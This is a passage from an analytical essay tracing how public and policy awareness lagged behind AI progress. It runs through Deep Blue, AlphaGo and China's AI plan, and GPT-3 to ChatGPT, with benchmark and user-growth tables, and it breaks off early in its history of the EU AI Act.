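Deep Blue first played Kasparov in February 1996. It won the opening game, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning champion under tournament conditions, but lost the match 4–2. For the rematch, IBM doubled the machine's speed and hired a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, to work on its chess knowledge. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) reports that doubling the hardware adds only 30–60 rating points to a chess program, which is about a year of ordinary progress.

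Regan also rated the moves, using a later and stronger program to evaluate them. On this measure Deep Blue played at 2915 in the match it lost and 2850 in the match it won, while Kasparov played at 2610 and then 2585. The margins of error are around 200 points or more, which could hide a real improvement, but the ratings don't suggest a sudden leap.

Most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six in the rematch, as Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) report in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*. Four out of six corresponds to a lead of 120 rating points. A simplified model can convert a rating difference into a chance of winning the match. It treats each game as two half-points and gives the machine a probability of winning each half-point equal to its expected score, which means that half of all games between equal players end in draws. The machine wins the match if it gets at least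 seven of the twelve half-points. In this model, its chance of winning is 7% if it is 120 rating points behind, 39% if it is level and 82% if it is 120 points ahead. A machine that gained 50 rating points a year would go from a 7% chance to an 82% chance in about five years.

A win by Deep Blue was therefore very likely within several years, though unlikely in any particular one. Luck also contributed to the result. In game two Kasparov resigned in a position he could have drawn. In game six he made a well-known error on his seventh move and resigned after 19 moves. If he had found the draw in game two and the other games had gone the same way, the match would have finished 3–3. Over the two matches together, he scored 6½ points to Deep Blue's 5½.

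### Why 1997 became the date

These details made little difference to the coverage. *Newsweek* put the match on its cover as "The Brain's Last Stand". IBM had a press room for 90 people but accredited more than 300. Schaeffer and Plaat recall articles that compared the effect of a Deep Blue victory on humanity's self-image to that of Galileo's and Darwin's work. The press took Kasparov's win in game one calmly, but his defeat in game two drew far more attention, and IBM's share price rose by more than four dollars. IBM had good reason to promote the event, since by its own account the 1996 match had brought it more than $250 million of free favourable advertising.

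Computers had already overtaken less famous players, but this drew far less attention because the results were team totals rather than the defeat of a famous player. At the Aegon tournament in The Hague, an annual match between teams of people and computers, the humans won 57½–23 in 1989, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Aegon 1989*. A few years later, 32 computers narrowly outscored 32 humans, by 98½ to 93½, as The Independent's *Chess* reported. In 1996 the computers won 162½–137½, though The Chesspedia notes that the top scorer was a human who won every game. By then computers were ahead of the average strong player but still behind the best.

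The public also saw a machine that nobody could buy, Deep Blue, which had 512 purpose-built chess chips. At the end of 1997, the best program on the Swedish rating list, on an ordinary computer, was rated about 400 points below Kasparov. Commercial programs drew matches with the new champion, Vladimir Kramnik, in 2002 and with Kasparov in 2003. In 2006, Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2, and Rybka passed the highest human rating. By 2009, a program on a pocket device scored 9½ out of 10 in a tournament.

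AI Impacts gives two dates for when chess AI became superhuman. Its page on chess trends gives 1997, the year of the match, while its 2020 page chooses 2006 and points out that winning a match doesn't prove a higher rating. In "The Chess Master and the Computer," published in The New York Review of Books in 2010, Kasparov wrote of "the critical years" in which computers challenged and then surpassed human players.

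The lag in public awareness depends on which capability we consider. A machine first beat a leading grandmaster in a tournament in 1988, seven to nine years before the Deep Blue matches drew wide attention. But that attention came nine years before ordinary programs became stronger than any human. Few people outside chess followed the later progress. In May 2023 the program Lc0 became the first to pass 3600 on the Swedish rating list, with a rating of 3610, according to *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023). Magnus Carlsen, whose peak rating of 2882 is the highest any human has reached, could expect to score about 1.5% against it.

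Much of the alarm in 1997 rested on an old belief that chess measures general intelligence. Kasparov shared it in 1989, when he followed his prediction about chess by asking whether anyone could imagine a machine writing a novel or poetry. Deep Blue could do neither, and American talk-show hosts joked that it couldn't jump over a fence or go on a date. The computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat called the victory an important milestone but thought it minor compared with the real-world problems that AI researchers were trying to solve. The match led to little policy, and governments had little to regulate in a machine that could only play chess.

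## AlphaGo in 2016 and the dispute over whether it was a leap

Professional Go players held out against computers for almost 20 years after Kasparov's defeat. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Go has far more possible moves than chess, and programmers had no quick way to calculate who was ahead in a position. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Chess programs had improved fairly steadily until they reached Kasparov's level, but people disagree about whether Go programs reached Lee's level in the same way.

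### Measuring programs in stones

Amateur Go ranks start at about 30 kyu for beginners, and as players improve they count down to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. Grace (2020) notes in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that the top ranks seem to be closer together than the lower ones. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, so people could measure the strength of programs decades before any could beat a professional in an even game.

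computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* converts such games to one scale. One amateur rank counts as one stone, one professional rank as a third of a stone, and a handicap of n stones as n − ½. A professional 9-dan equals a notional amateur 9-dan. If such a player gives a program four stones and loses, the program's strength is about 9 − 3½, or 5½ dan.

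| Date | Result | Handicap | Implied strength of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1997 | Handtalk wins two of three games against 6-dan trainees | 11 stones | 6 kyu |
| August 2008 | MoGo beats an 8-dan professional | 9 stones | 1 kyu |
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone beats a 9-dan professional | 4 stones | 5–6 dan |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo beats Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, 5–0 | none | above 6 dan |
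| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, a 9-dan professional, 4–1 | none | 9 dan or more |

These figures come from single games or short matches on very different computers, so any of them could be off by a stone or two. If they are right, programs gained less than half a stone a year between 1997 and 2008, and more than one stone a year between 2008 and 2013.

The change came from a new way of searching. From about 2000 to 2006, according to computer-go.info, faster processors hardly helped Go programs, because they couldn't use the extra power to read deeper as chess programs did. In 2006 programmers introduced a method called UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays out thousands of partly random games from the current position and counts who wins. To decide which move to try next, it picks the one with the highest value of

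w/n + c√(ln N / n),

where n is the number of games it has tried with that move, w is how many of those it won, N is the number of games tried in total and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves it has hardly tried. Many processors can play out games at once, so extra hardware became useful again.

Progress then slowed. In 2014 Crazy Stone still needed a four-stone handicap to beat a 9-dan professional. Late that year, programmers began to use deep neural networks, which learn from examples. In December a team that included DeepMind researchers reported that a network trained on human games beat an older program, GnuGo, 97% of the time without looking ahead. By the end of 2015, Facebook's Darkforest combined a network with tree search and played at about 5 dan on a public server, roughly level with the best programs at the time.

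### From Fan Hui to Lee Sedol

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the two kinds of network AlphaGo used. A policy network suggests promising moves and a value network estimates who is winning, so the search examines fewer moves and doesn't have to play every game out to the end.

DeepMind first tested AlphaGo against a professional in October 2015, when it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in all five formal games, though Fan won two of five faster, informal ones. The public learned of this in late January 2016, when *Nature* published the paper. AlphaGo drew wide attention in March, when it played Lee Sedol, five months after the games against Fan. Ordinary players couldn't use a program of this kind until February 2017, when an open one called Leela appeared.

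Lee had expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. On the scale above, he was more than two stones stronger than Fan, so the October games gave him good reason to be confident. But AlphaGo had kept improving in private, and Lee was preparing to play the version from five months earlier.

### Yudkowsky's decade and Brundage's discount

When AlphaGo's result was announced on 27 January 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, wrote that it was a sign that little time remained, unlike Kasparov's defeat at chess. He argued that human masters play Go largely by intuition, and that a learning method that could acquire something similar might work in many other areas. He also wrote that the result was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go, an observation he credited to the paper.

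Silver and colleagues wrote that such a win was "previously thought to be at least a decade away", but that expectation may have been poor. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that programs were gaining about one dan a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade. The best programs were then around 6 dan, so his forecast follows if each of the nine professional ranks takes another year. But if each rank is worth only a third of a stone, the remaining distance is about three stones, which would take about three years at one stone a year.

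Miles Brundage, then a researcher in AI policy at Arizona State University, argued in early 2016 that much of the apparent jump came from more hardware, data and effort. He also noted that the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in 2011 and expected programs to overtake the best humans in about four years. Extrapolating from the table above produces a similar date. A program at 5½ dan in March 2013, gaining stones at the rate of the previous five years, would reach 9 dan in about March 2016. Two games can't establish a trend, so getting the exact month right is luck, but nothing in the record of those years suggested that it would take another decade.

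The paper's ratings give a rough measure of the jump. Crazy Stone rated 1929 on an Elo-type scale. AlphaGo rated 961 points higher when running on a single machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run neural networks quickly). With a four-stone handicap in Crazy Stone's favor, AlphaGo won 77% of the games, which corresponds to a lead of 210 points. The four stones were therefore worth about 750 points, or roughly 200 each. Grace's 2013 survey of algorithmic progress found an average gain of about one stone a year over three decades, so 200 points is about a year of progress.

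| Version of AlphaGo | Rating | Lead over Crazy Stone | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015, one GPU | 2181 | 252 | 1 |
| October 2015, two GPUs | 2738 | 809 | 4 |
| October 2015, eight GPUs | 2890 | 961 | 5 |
| October 2015, 176 GPUs (used against Fan) | 3140 | 1211 | 6 |
| March 2016, Google's own AI chips (used against Lee) | 3739 | 1810 | 9 |

The last rating comes from a later DeepMind paper, and ratings based on games between programs can exaggerate differences. Even so, the table shows that AlphaGo's lead over the trend depends heavily on what is held fixed. AlphaGo was barely ahead with one GPU but about four years ahead with two, so the first row probably reflects a program severely short of computing power more than the true value of the method. The version that beat Lee comes close to Yudkowsky's decade. If the slower years from 1997 to 2008 are taken as the trend,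 the October version reaches a decade too, because its six stones equal 12 years of progress at half a stone a year.

Hardware explains less of AlphaGo's lead than its quantity suggests. Some programs at an event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors, plus GPUs, against Fan. That difference is about nine doublings, or 18 years of progress at the usual rate of one doubling every two years. But AlphaGo already had most of its lead on a single machine with eight GPUs, and moving to the full system added only 250 points, little more than one stone.

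But AlphaGo also needed hardware for training. DeepMind trained its networks on about 30 million positions from human games and a similar number from games the program played against itself, which took 50 GPUs about four weeks. The human games were public, so rivals could have used them too, but they didn't have the computing power or the staff. Rémi Coulom alone wrote most of Crazy Stone, while the AlphaGo paper has 20 authors.

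Brundage's adjustment makes sense for judging how far DeepMind's ideas were ahead of other people's. It makes less sense for predicting in 2014 when a machine would beat the champion, since Google could spend far more than a hobbyist. On the unadjusted figures, the jump was real and larger than the four-year jump in chess ratings in 2008, though it probably fell short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a large discontinuity.

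AI Impacts hasn't settled the dispute. On a page for the group, Grace dates the progress of Go programs from better than human beginners by 1987 to superhuman in 2017, but doesn't say whether AlphaGo was a discontinuity. Grace chose 2017 because AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, that May, and a new version in October won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten him. Even if Ke could have won as many as 89% of games against the May version, the October version would still have been at least his equal.

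### What the old trend couldn't show

For most of its history, the record of progress in computer Go measured what individuals and small companies could do with little money, so it gave no indication of how fast programs would improve once a rich laboratory took up the problem. The site computer-go.info lists corporate sponsorship among the reasons for the later improvement, and dates the sponsorship from early 2016, "and probably earlier but privately". The wiki page *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* raises the question of whether the jump would have appeared at all if there had been an economic incentive to play Go well. It might not have, since steady investment could have spread the same gains over many years.

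Chess surprised people for a different reason. The trend there was a good guide, but most people weren't following it. In Go, even someone who had plotted every handicap game could have been wrong by several years. It would have been more useful to watch who was starting to work on the problem. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the promising network result came out that December, ten months before the games against Fan.

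### Was it China's Sputnik moment?

Governments reacted to the Lee match at very different speeds. On 17 March 2016, two days after the last game, South Korea announced one trillion won (about $860 million) for AI research over five years. The State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) is usually considered China's main response. It was dated 8 July and released on 20 July, 16 months after the match, and set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) calculates that the plan's first target, a core AI industry of 150 billion yuan in 2020, meant growing the industry about tenfold in three years.

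Many accounts call AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into spending more on science in 1957. Quartz's *China got a wake up call on AI*, Axios' *Sunday's technology stories* (2017) and Ding all draw on the same article in *The New York Times*, which quoted two unnamed professors who had advised the government. Later versions are bolder. The Belfer Center at Harvard traces the strategy to President Xi Jinping's personal reaction to the defeat of the Go champion. The investor Kai-Fu Lee identifies the Sputnik moment as the match against Ke Jie, who is Chinese. But that match ended only six weeks before the date on the plan, and by then the policy was well under way:

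| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2015 | "Made in China 2025" promotes robotics and smart manufacturing |
| July 2015 | The "Internet Plus" guideline includes AI |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | The government issues a three-year plan for the AI industry |
| July–August 2016 | The government announces 15 science "megaprojects", none of them for AI as a whole |
| October 2016 | The White House publishes the first of three reports on AI |
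| February 2017 | "AI 2.0" becomes the 16th megaproject |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The State Council releases the national plan |

Planning had begun before either match. In June 2015, according to Data Science Central, Premier Li Keqiang named AI as a major task within Internet Plus. Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) mentions even older research programmes that supported AI, and notes that by 2015 the head of the search company Baidu was calling for a "China Brain" project. Synced (2020) describes a paper by researchers from 12 Chinese institutions that dates the national plan from 2015 to 2030. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) argues that the government was following private companies that had invested in AI for years.

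Bureaucratic motives also shaped the plan. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) attribute it to a science ministry that was losing influence and wanted to stay relevant. They call it "a Santa's list" of goals, with little on how to reach them beyond spending money.

Still, AlphaGo affected officials. Searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu had their biggest spike of 2016 just after the Lee match, and in April military thinkers held a workshop on what the games meant for command decisions. AI's promotion to a megaproject is harder to attribute to the match. The government left AI off the list of megaprojects four months after Lee's defeat and added it seven months after that, by which time the White House had published its reports. Some analysts see similarities between those reports and the Chinese plan. Kania (2018), in *New Frontiers of Chinese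 Defense Innovation*, writes that AlphaGo's win over Lee seems to have "catalyzed in part" the decision to draw up the plan, and that the American reports made the win look like further evidence of a US lead. This account fits the dates better than stronger claims about the match's effect. The match was a focusing event, a sudden and visible event that moves an issue up the political agenda, and it sped up a policy that already existed.

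The Chinese plan then caused alarm in the United States. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, US technology and defence circles noticed it immediately, and fears of losing an AI race to China emerged in 2017.

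## From GPT-3 to ChatGPT, 2020 to 2023

Hardly anyone who read about Deep Blue or AlphaGo could play against them, but ChatGPT was open to everybody. On 30 November 2022, the San Francisco company OpenAI put it on a free web page where people could type a question or request and get a written answer. Within five days it had a million users. The underlying language model wasn't new, though. OpenAI (2022) wrote in the launch post that the model had finished training early that year, and software developers had been using closely related models for months.

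### What GPT-3 could do in 2020

A language model learns to predict the next fragment of text by training on a huge collection of writing. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). That was ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. The main finding was that GPT-3 could pick up a task from examples in the prompt, the text the user types, without further training. For example, a user could type a few dozen solved additions and then the one they wanted solved.

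*A survey on GPT-3* (2022) reports that GPT-3 got 34% of three-digit additions right when the user only stated the problem, and 80% when the user gave examples first. For four-digit additions, the figures were 4% and 26%. Brown and colleagues also found that people had difficulty telling GPT-3's news articles from human ones.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, while its three smaller versions scored 25–26%, about what guessing would give. Anyone following only this test would have seen an ability appear suddenly, although the average over 42 other benchmarks rose fairly smoothly with model size.

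OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API, which lets programmers use a model inside their own software, and people applied for access through a waiting list. Customers could also use the Playground, a web page where the model continued text they typed. Specialists noticed GPT-3 quickly. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), published 21 months before ChatGPT's release, reports a discussion whose participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Several of them expected the trend to continue.

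### Training a model to answer

GPT-3 continued text, which didn't always mean answering a question, since on the web a question is often followed by another question. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared six OpenAI models on 21 sets of language tasks. On most of the sets used to check this behavior, GPT-3 rarely produced a usable answer unless the prompt ended with a cue such as the word "Answer".

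OpenAI's remedy was InstructGPT, which it released in January 2022. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. A team of 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts. On its own it is called instruction tuning.
2. The contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A second model, the reward model, learned from the rankings to give each answer a score r.
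3. GPT-3 answered another 31,000 prompts, and training made answers with high scores more likely.

The second and third steps are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model treats a ranking much as the Elo system treats a chess game:

probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many. When GPT-3's prompt included worked examples, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time. On the Elo scale used in chess, 85% is a lead of about 300 points and 71% a lead of about 155, so skilful prompting closed roughly half the gap.

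InstructGPT was also more reliable than GPT-3. On tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, GPT-3 made something up 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. If errors are independent, the chance of getting five summaries with nothing made up is 7% with GPT-3 and 31% with InstructGPT. Neither rate is good, but the second is high enough for some people to keep using the model.

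Ordinary benchmarks hardly showed this improvement, and scores on some fell until the researchers adjusted the training. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two large collections of public benchmark-style tasks, but the contractors preferred the resulting models to a baseline only 27% and 30% of the time, compared with 73% for InstructGPT. One reason is that about 57% of customers' prompts asked for ideas or new text, while many benchmarks test classification and short factual answers.

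### The GPT-3.5 models

In 2022 OpenAI built a stronger base model, code-davinci-002, whose training data included billions of lines of program code. Two tuned versions followed: text-davinci-002, which learned from good examples, and text-davinci-003, which added RLHF. As VentureBeat (2022) reported, OpenAI announced text-davinci-003 on a Monday at the end of November. ChatGPT came out on the Wednesday. Fu, Ou and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Thought Hub*, collected most of these scores:

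| Model | Available from | Who could use it | MMLU | School maths problems (GSM8K) | Short programs (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | API customers, after a waiting list | 43.9% | – | – |
| InstructGPT | January 2022 | API customers | – | – | – |
| code-davinci-002 | 2022 | API customers | 64.5% | 66.6% | 47.0% |
| text-davinci-002 | 2022 | API customers | 60.0% | 55.4% | – |
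| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | API customers | 64.6% | – | – |
| ChatGPT (as gpt-3.5-turbo) | 30 November 2022 | anyone, free | 67.3% | 74.9% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | mainly paying users | 86.4% | 92.0% | 67.0% |

The ChatGPT scores come from gpt-3.5-turbo, the version available to developers by March 2023, so some of the gain may have come after the launch. The scores also come from several research groups that used different methods.

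### Did anything technical change?

People who had followed the field often said that ChatGPT contained nothing new, and some of its makers nearly agreed. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of them three months after the launch for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that the models' raw abilities on standard benchmarks "don't actually differ substantially". Jan Leike, who led the alignment team, said that the same basic models had been available through the API for almost a year.

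The scores mostly support the view that the models improved little in the months just before the launch. Between code-davinci-002 and ChatGPT, MMLU rose by about three points and the programming score by one. The exception was school maths, which rose by eight. The older model was better on some tasks. When Ye and colleagues tested how well the models recognised opinions in laptop reviews, without examples in the prompt, code-davinci-002 scored about 93% and gpt-3.5-turbo about 86%, though they tested the older model on only 100 reviews. They concluded that RLHF made answers more human-like without making the model much better at language tasks.

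The claim is wrong for the period since 2020 as a whole. The rise from 44% to 67% on MMLU understates the improvement, because both scores include lucky guesses. If a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest among four options, GPT-3 knew about 25% of them and ChatGPT about 56%. Even between the 2022 models, the benchmarks did not measure what OpenAI had worked on most, which was conversation. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, told Heaven that the added conversational data "had a big positive impact". Users could ask ChatGPT follow-up questions and correct a first request that had gone wrong.

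The ECI suggests that any jump in measured capability came well before the launch. Epoch AI dates GPT-3.5 to March 2022, eight months before the public saw it, and gives it 118.6 points, compared with 110.0 for the best model of that January. The difference equals roughly a year of progress at the trend before April 2024, which was about eight points a year. This is weak evidence, because the 90% interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122 and Epoch AI warns against relying on estimates from before 2023.

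GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and scored 125.8, seven points more than GPT-3.5 from a year earlier. That is about the usual rate of progress. The Decoder nevertheless calls it "a genuine outlier at launch", because no rival overtook it for about a year. On MMLU, the step from ChatGPT to GPT-4 was 19 points, far larger than the one from the earlier 2022 models to ChatGPT. But OpenAI wrote, in a passage that Fu and colleagues quote, that the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can be subtle in casual conversation, which was how most people had met ChatGPT.

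### What OpenAI expected

OpenAI's own employees had low expectations for ChatGPT. The software developer Willison (2023) quotes an account in which some of them bet on how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people used it within five days. Many employees who weren't directly involved didn't notice the launch.

According to a *Forbes* report quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his colleagues shelved the chatbot in the autumn of 2022 to work on more specialised products. They changed their minds in November after those products failed to catch on internally. Greg Brockman, the company's president, recalled, "None of us were that enamored by it." A press history on techyes (2024) adds that some of the team wanted to wait for GPT-4, which was already in development, while others worried that competitors would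 release chatbots first. If OpenAI had waited, the public would have gone straight from almost no experience of such systems to a model that scored 86% on MMLU, even though research would have progressed no faster.

Most of these recollections date from after ChatGPT's success, when a story of modest expectations makes the success look more impressive. The account of the bet comes from one unnamed employee. But Altman called ChatGPT "an early demo" and "very much a research release" when he announced it on launch day, and a company that expects a huge audience rarely describes its product that way. He also predicted that language interfaces would be "a big deal", however.

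The staff knew what the model could do but misjudged how other people would react. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that they worked on the models so much that they forgot "how surprising they can be for the outside world". They were comparing ChatGPT with text-davinci-002, while most of its new users were comparing it with the assistant on their phone or had nothing to compare it with. Fedus said the team was also pessimistic because many earlier attempts at a general chatbot had failed, although a private trial had given them some confidence.

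### News, tweets and searches

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. The articles came from the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after. The average number of articles rose from 132 a month to 842, a little over sixfold, although the paper's abstract gives the increase as tenfold. Some sites had barely covered AI before the launch; only about 1% of Fox News's articles in the sample came from the first six months. The researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, so the true rise could be smaller.

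At most sites, between half and three quarters of the later articles mentioned ChatGPT by name. If that holds for the whole sample, at least 200 articles a month discussed AI without mentioning ChatGPT, which is more than the earlier total.

The coverage also focused more on the dangers of AI. A program labelled the type of situation each sentence described, and the share of articles with at least one danger-related sentence rose from 38% to 45%. Two people then read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from before the launch and half from after. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Fraud and cheating explain part of the change, and the share of vague warnings about AI in general roughly doubled. The share of sentences that described AI like a person fell slightly, from 3.2%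 to 2.3%, even though AI could now chat.

*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) treats ChatGPT's launch as a focusing event and studies the reaction on Twitter. The study covers 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT, posted by 1.6 million users between 30 November 2022 and 1 February 2023. A language model classified 31% of the tweets as positive, 51% as neutral and the rest as negative, and agreed with human checkers 87% of the time. People whose jobs involve programming tended to join the discussion early, while those whose jobs involve writing joined later and were less positive. The discussion grew more critical mainly because sceptics joined, and much less because enthusiasts changed their minds.

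In this study, users began discussing ChatGPT less suddenly than the usual story suggests. About 20% of them joined the discussion in the first 12 days, which made up 19% of the period, so new people were joining at about the same average rate then as afterwards. The number of tweets dipped from mid-December until the new year, then rose again in January as news came out about Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and a paid version of ChatGPT. Twitter users follow technology more closely than most people do, so the wider public probably noticed later still.

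Search data show a sharp rise too, though its size is hard to measure. Citing Google Trends, Ryazanov and colleagues describe public interest as "several orders of magnitude higher" than in the previous year. Google scales those charts from 0 to 100, so they can't reliably show a rise that large. Searches for "ChatGPT" also started from zero because the name was new.

Surveys give a better idea of how many people had noticed. By the spring of 2023 a majority of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, according to a Pew Research Center survey that VentureBeat (2023) cites, but a Pew poll that March found only 14% of adults had tried it. Narayanan later gave 40% as the share of American adults who use any generative AI.

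### From one million users to 1.2 billion

The user counts come from different measures, which headlines often mix:

| Date | Measure | Number |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | users after five days | 1 million |
| January 2023 | visitors per day | 13 million |
| January 2023 | monthly users, as estimated by the bank UBS | 100 million |
| November 2023 | weekly users | 100 million |
| October 2025 | weekly users | over 800 million |
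| September 2026 | OpenAI's weekly users in all | 1.2 billion |

ChatGPT's user base grew by far the fastest in the first two months, when the model hardly changed. Weekly users then doubled about every eight months until October 2025 and increased by about half in the following year. Over the same period, the ECI of the best models rose faster than before. User numbers are a better record of when people found out about AI than of how fast it was improving.

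### What caused the shock?

ChatGPT's success depended on more than better-behaved answers and a chat format, both of which existed before its launch. InstructGPT gave better-behaved answers in January 2022, but hardly anyone outside the industry noticed. OpenAI demonstrated a chatbot at Microsoft's Build conference for developers in 2022, and techyes reports that it generated "virtually no buzz". People who saw that demonstration couldn't try the chatbot at home, whereas anyone could open ChatGPT's page and use it without writing a program. The Conversation (2023) argues that the success shows "the power of a good interface", and the sequence of events fits this well. At the launch on 30 November, OpenAI added free access for everyone and further training on conversations.

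Much of ChatGPT's publicity then came from people sharing its output. Schulman recalled his Twitter feed filling up with screenshots of ChatGPT. Readers could judge these conversations without any technical knowledge, but it probably mattered more that the screenshots showed something they might want done. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E caused much less discussion, although pictures are at least as easy to share. Rauchfleisch and colleagues suggest that this is because far more jobs involve writing than making images.

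Press coverage made the event much bigger, but it can't have started it, since the first million users arrived within five days of a launch that OpenAI hardly promoted. Rauchfleisch and colleagues describe the launch as "a carefully staged, high-visibility occasion", but that fits an Apple product launch better than one that many of OpenAI's own employees missed. OpenAI did invite everyone to take part by making the page free, and users then turned the launch into a public event.

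Within days of ChatGPT's release, well-known people in technology were praising it in public. VentureBeat's chronology includes Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, and Elon Musk, who called it "scary good". Microsoft's endorsement came in January 2023, too late to explain the first wave, though it probably contributed to the second. It also gave companies and officials a reason to take ChatGPT seriously. Lawmakers were discussing ChatGPT in Senate hearings by May.

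Some of the shock also came from people overestimating ChatGPT, after two years in which the public had underestimated language models. People normally take fluent writing as a sign that the writer knows the subject, and ChatGPT was fluent even when it was wrong. In the first week of December, Narayanan tried some basic questions about information security and warned that users can't tell when an answer is wrong unless they already know the right one. Altman wrote on 10 December that ChatGPT was good enough at some things "to create a misleading impression of greatness".

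### If GPT-3 had come with a free page in 2020

If the interface caused the shock, OpenAI could have produced the same shock two years earlier by putting GPT-3 on a free web page. Nobody tried this, but later comparisons give some idea of what would have happened.

The raw model would have disappointed most visitors, because a plain request often produced no usable answer and few of them would have known to type a series of examples first. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that even paying customers didn't often send GPT-3 plain instructions, so the contractors had to write the first ones used to train InstructGPT.

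A web page could have hidden some of this by adding the cue words itself, or by placing a few examples of helpful conversation before the visitor's text. The 71% figure gives a rough idea of how much this would have helped, because it compares InstructGPT with a GPT-3 that had such help. GPT-3 would have come much closer, but it would still have lost more than two comparisons out of three. It could also process only 2,048 tokens at a time, perhaps 1,500 words, and the hidden examples would have used up part of that space. It would also have contained far less knowledge than ChatGPT.

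Cost was another obstacle. Ye and colleagues report that the price of using gpt-3.5-turbo was a tenth that of text-davinci-003. Prices aren't the same as running costs, but a free service for millions of people would probably have been much more expensive to run on the models of 2020.

GPT-3 would still have amazed some people, since it wrote news articles that could pass for human work and impressed specialists who had access to it. Most likely, though, people would have shared fewer screenshots, many of them showing absurd answers, and fewer people would have come back the following week. The public might then have dismissed chatbots for a while, as some of OpenAI's own staff had done because of earlier failures.

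A free page in the spring of 2022, however, would probably have caused much of the same shock as ChatGPT. By then OpenAI had the GPT-3.5 base model and a version tuned to follow instructions, with scores not far below ChatGPT's. The model still lacked conversational training, but Leike's remark about the API suggests that most of the rest was there.

On that reading, the awareness lag from GPT-3's first scores to ChatGPT was 30 months, but only the last eight were mainly a failure to notice. For about the first 22 months, the public had little reason to be shocked, because the available models were too awkward for ordinary use. During the last eight, developers could pay to use a model close to ChatGPT, but almost nobody else knew about it.

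## How ChatGPT changed the timing of AI law

OpenAI published GPT-3's test scores in May 2020 and released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. By then the European Union had a 19-month-old draft law on AI, while the US Congress had nothing comparable close to passage. The launch therefore changed the EU law's scope more than its timing. In Washington, it led to hearings and an executive order that lasted less than 15 months. Four years after the launch, Congress still hasn't passed a law on frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time.

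### The European draft before ChatGPT

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its draft of the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict duties for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications or marking exams. It also required chatbots to make clear that they are machines. But it had no specific rules for general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can put to many uses. A company that sells recruitment software can state its product's intended purpose, but OpenAI can't usefully do so for a model that writes recipes, computer code and cover letters.

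The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament then each prepared their own version before negotiating a final one:

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | no specific rules |
| November 2021 | Council draft under Slovenia's chairmanship | exempt unless somebody gives it a purpose that the law covers |
| May 2022 | Council draft under France's chairmanship | some high-risk duties if it could have high-risk uses |
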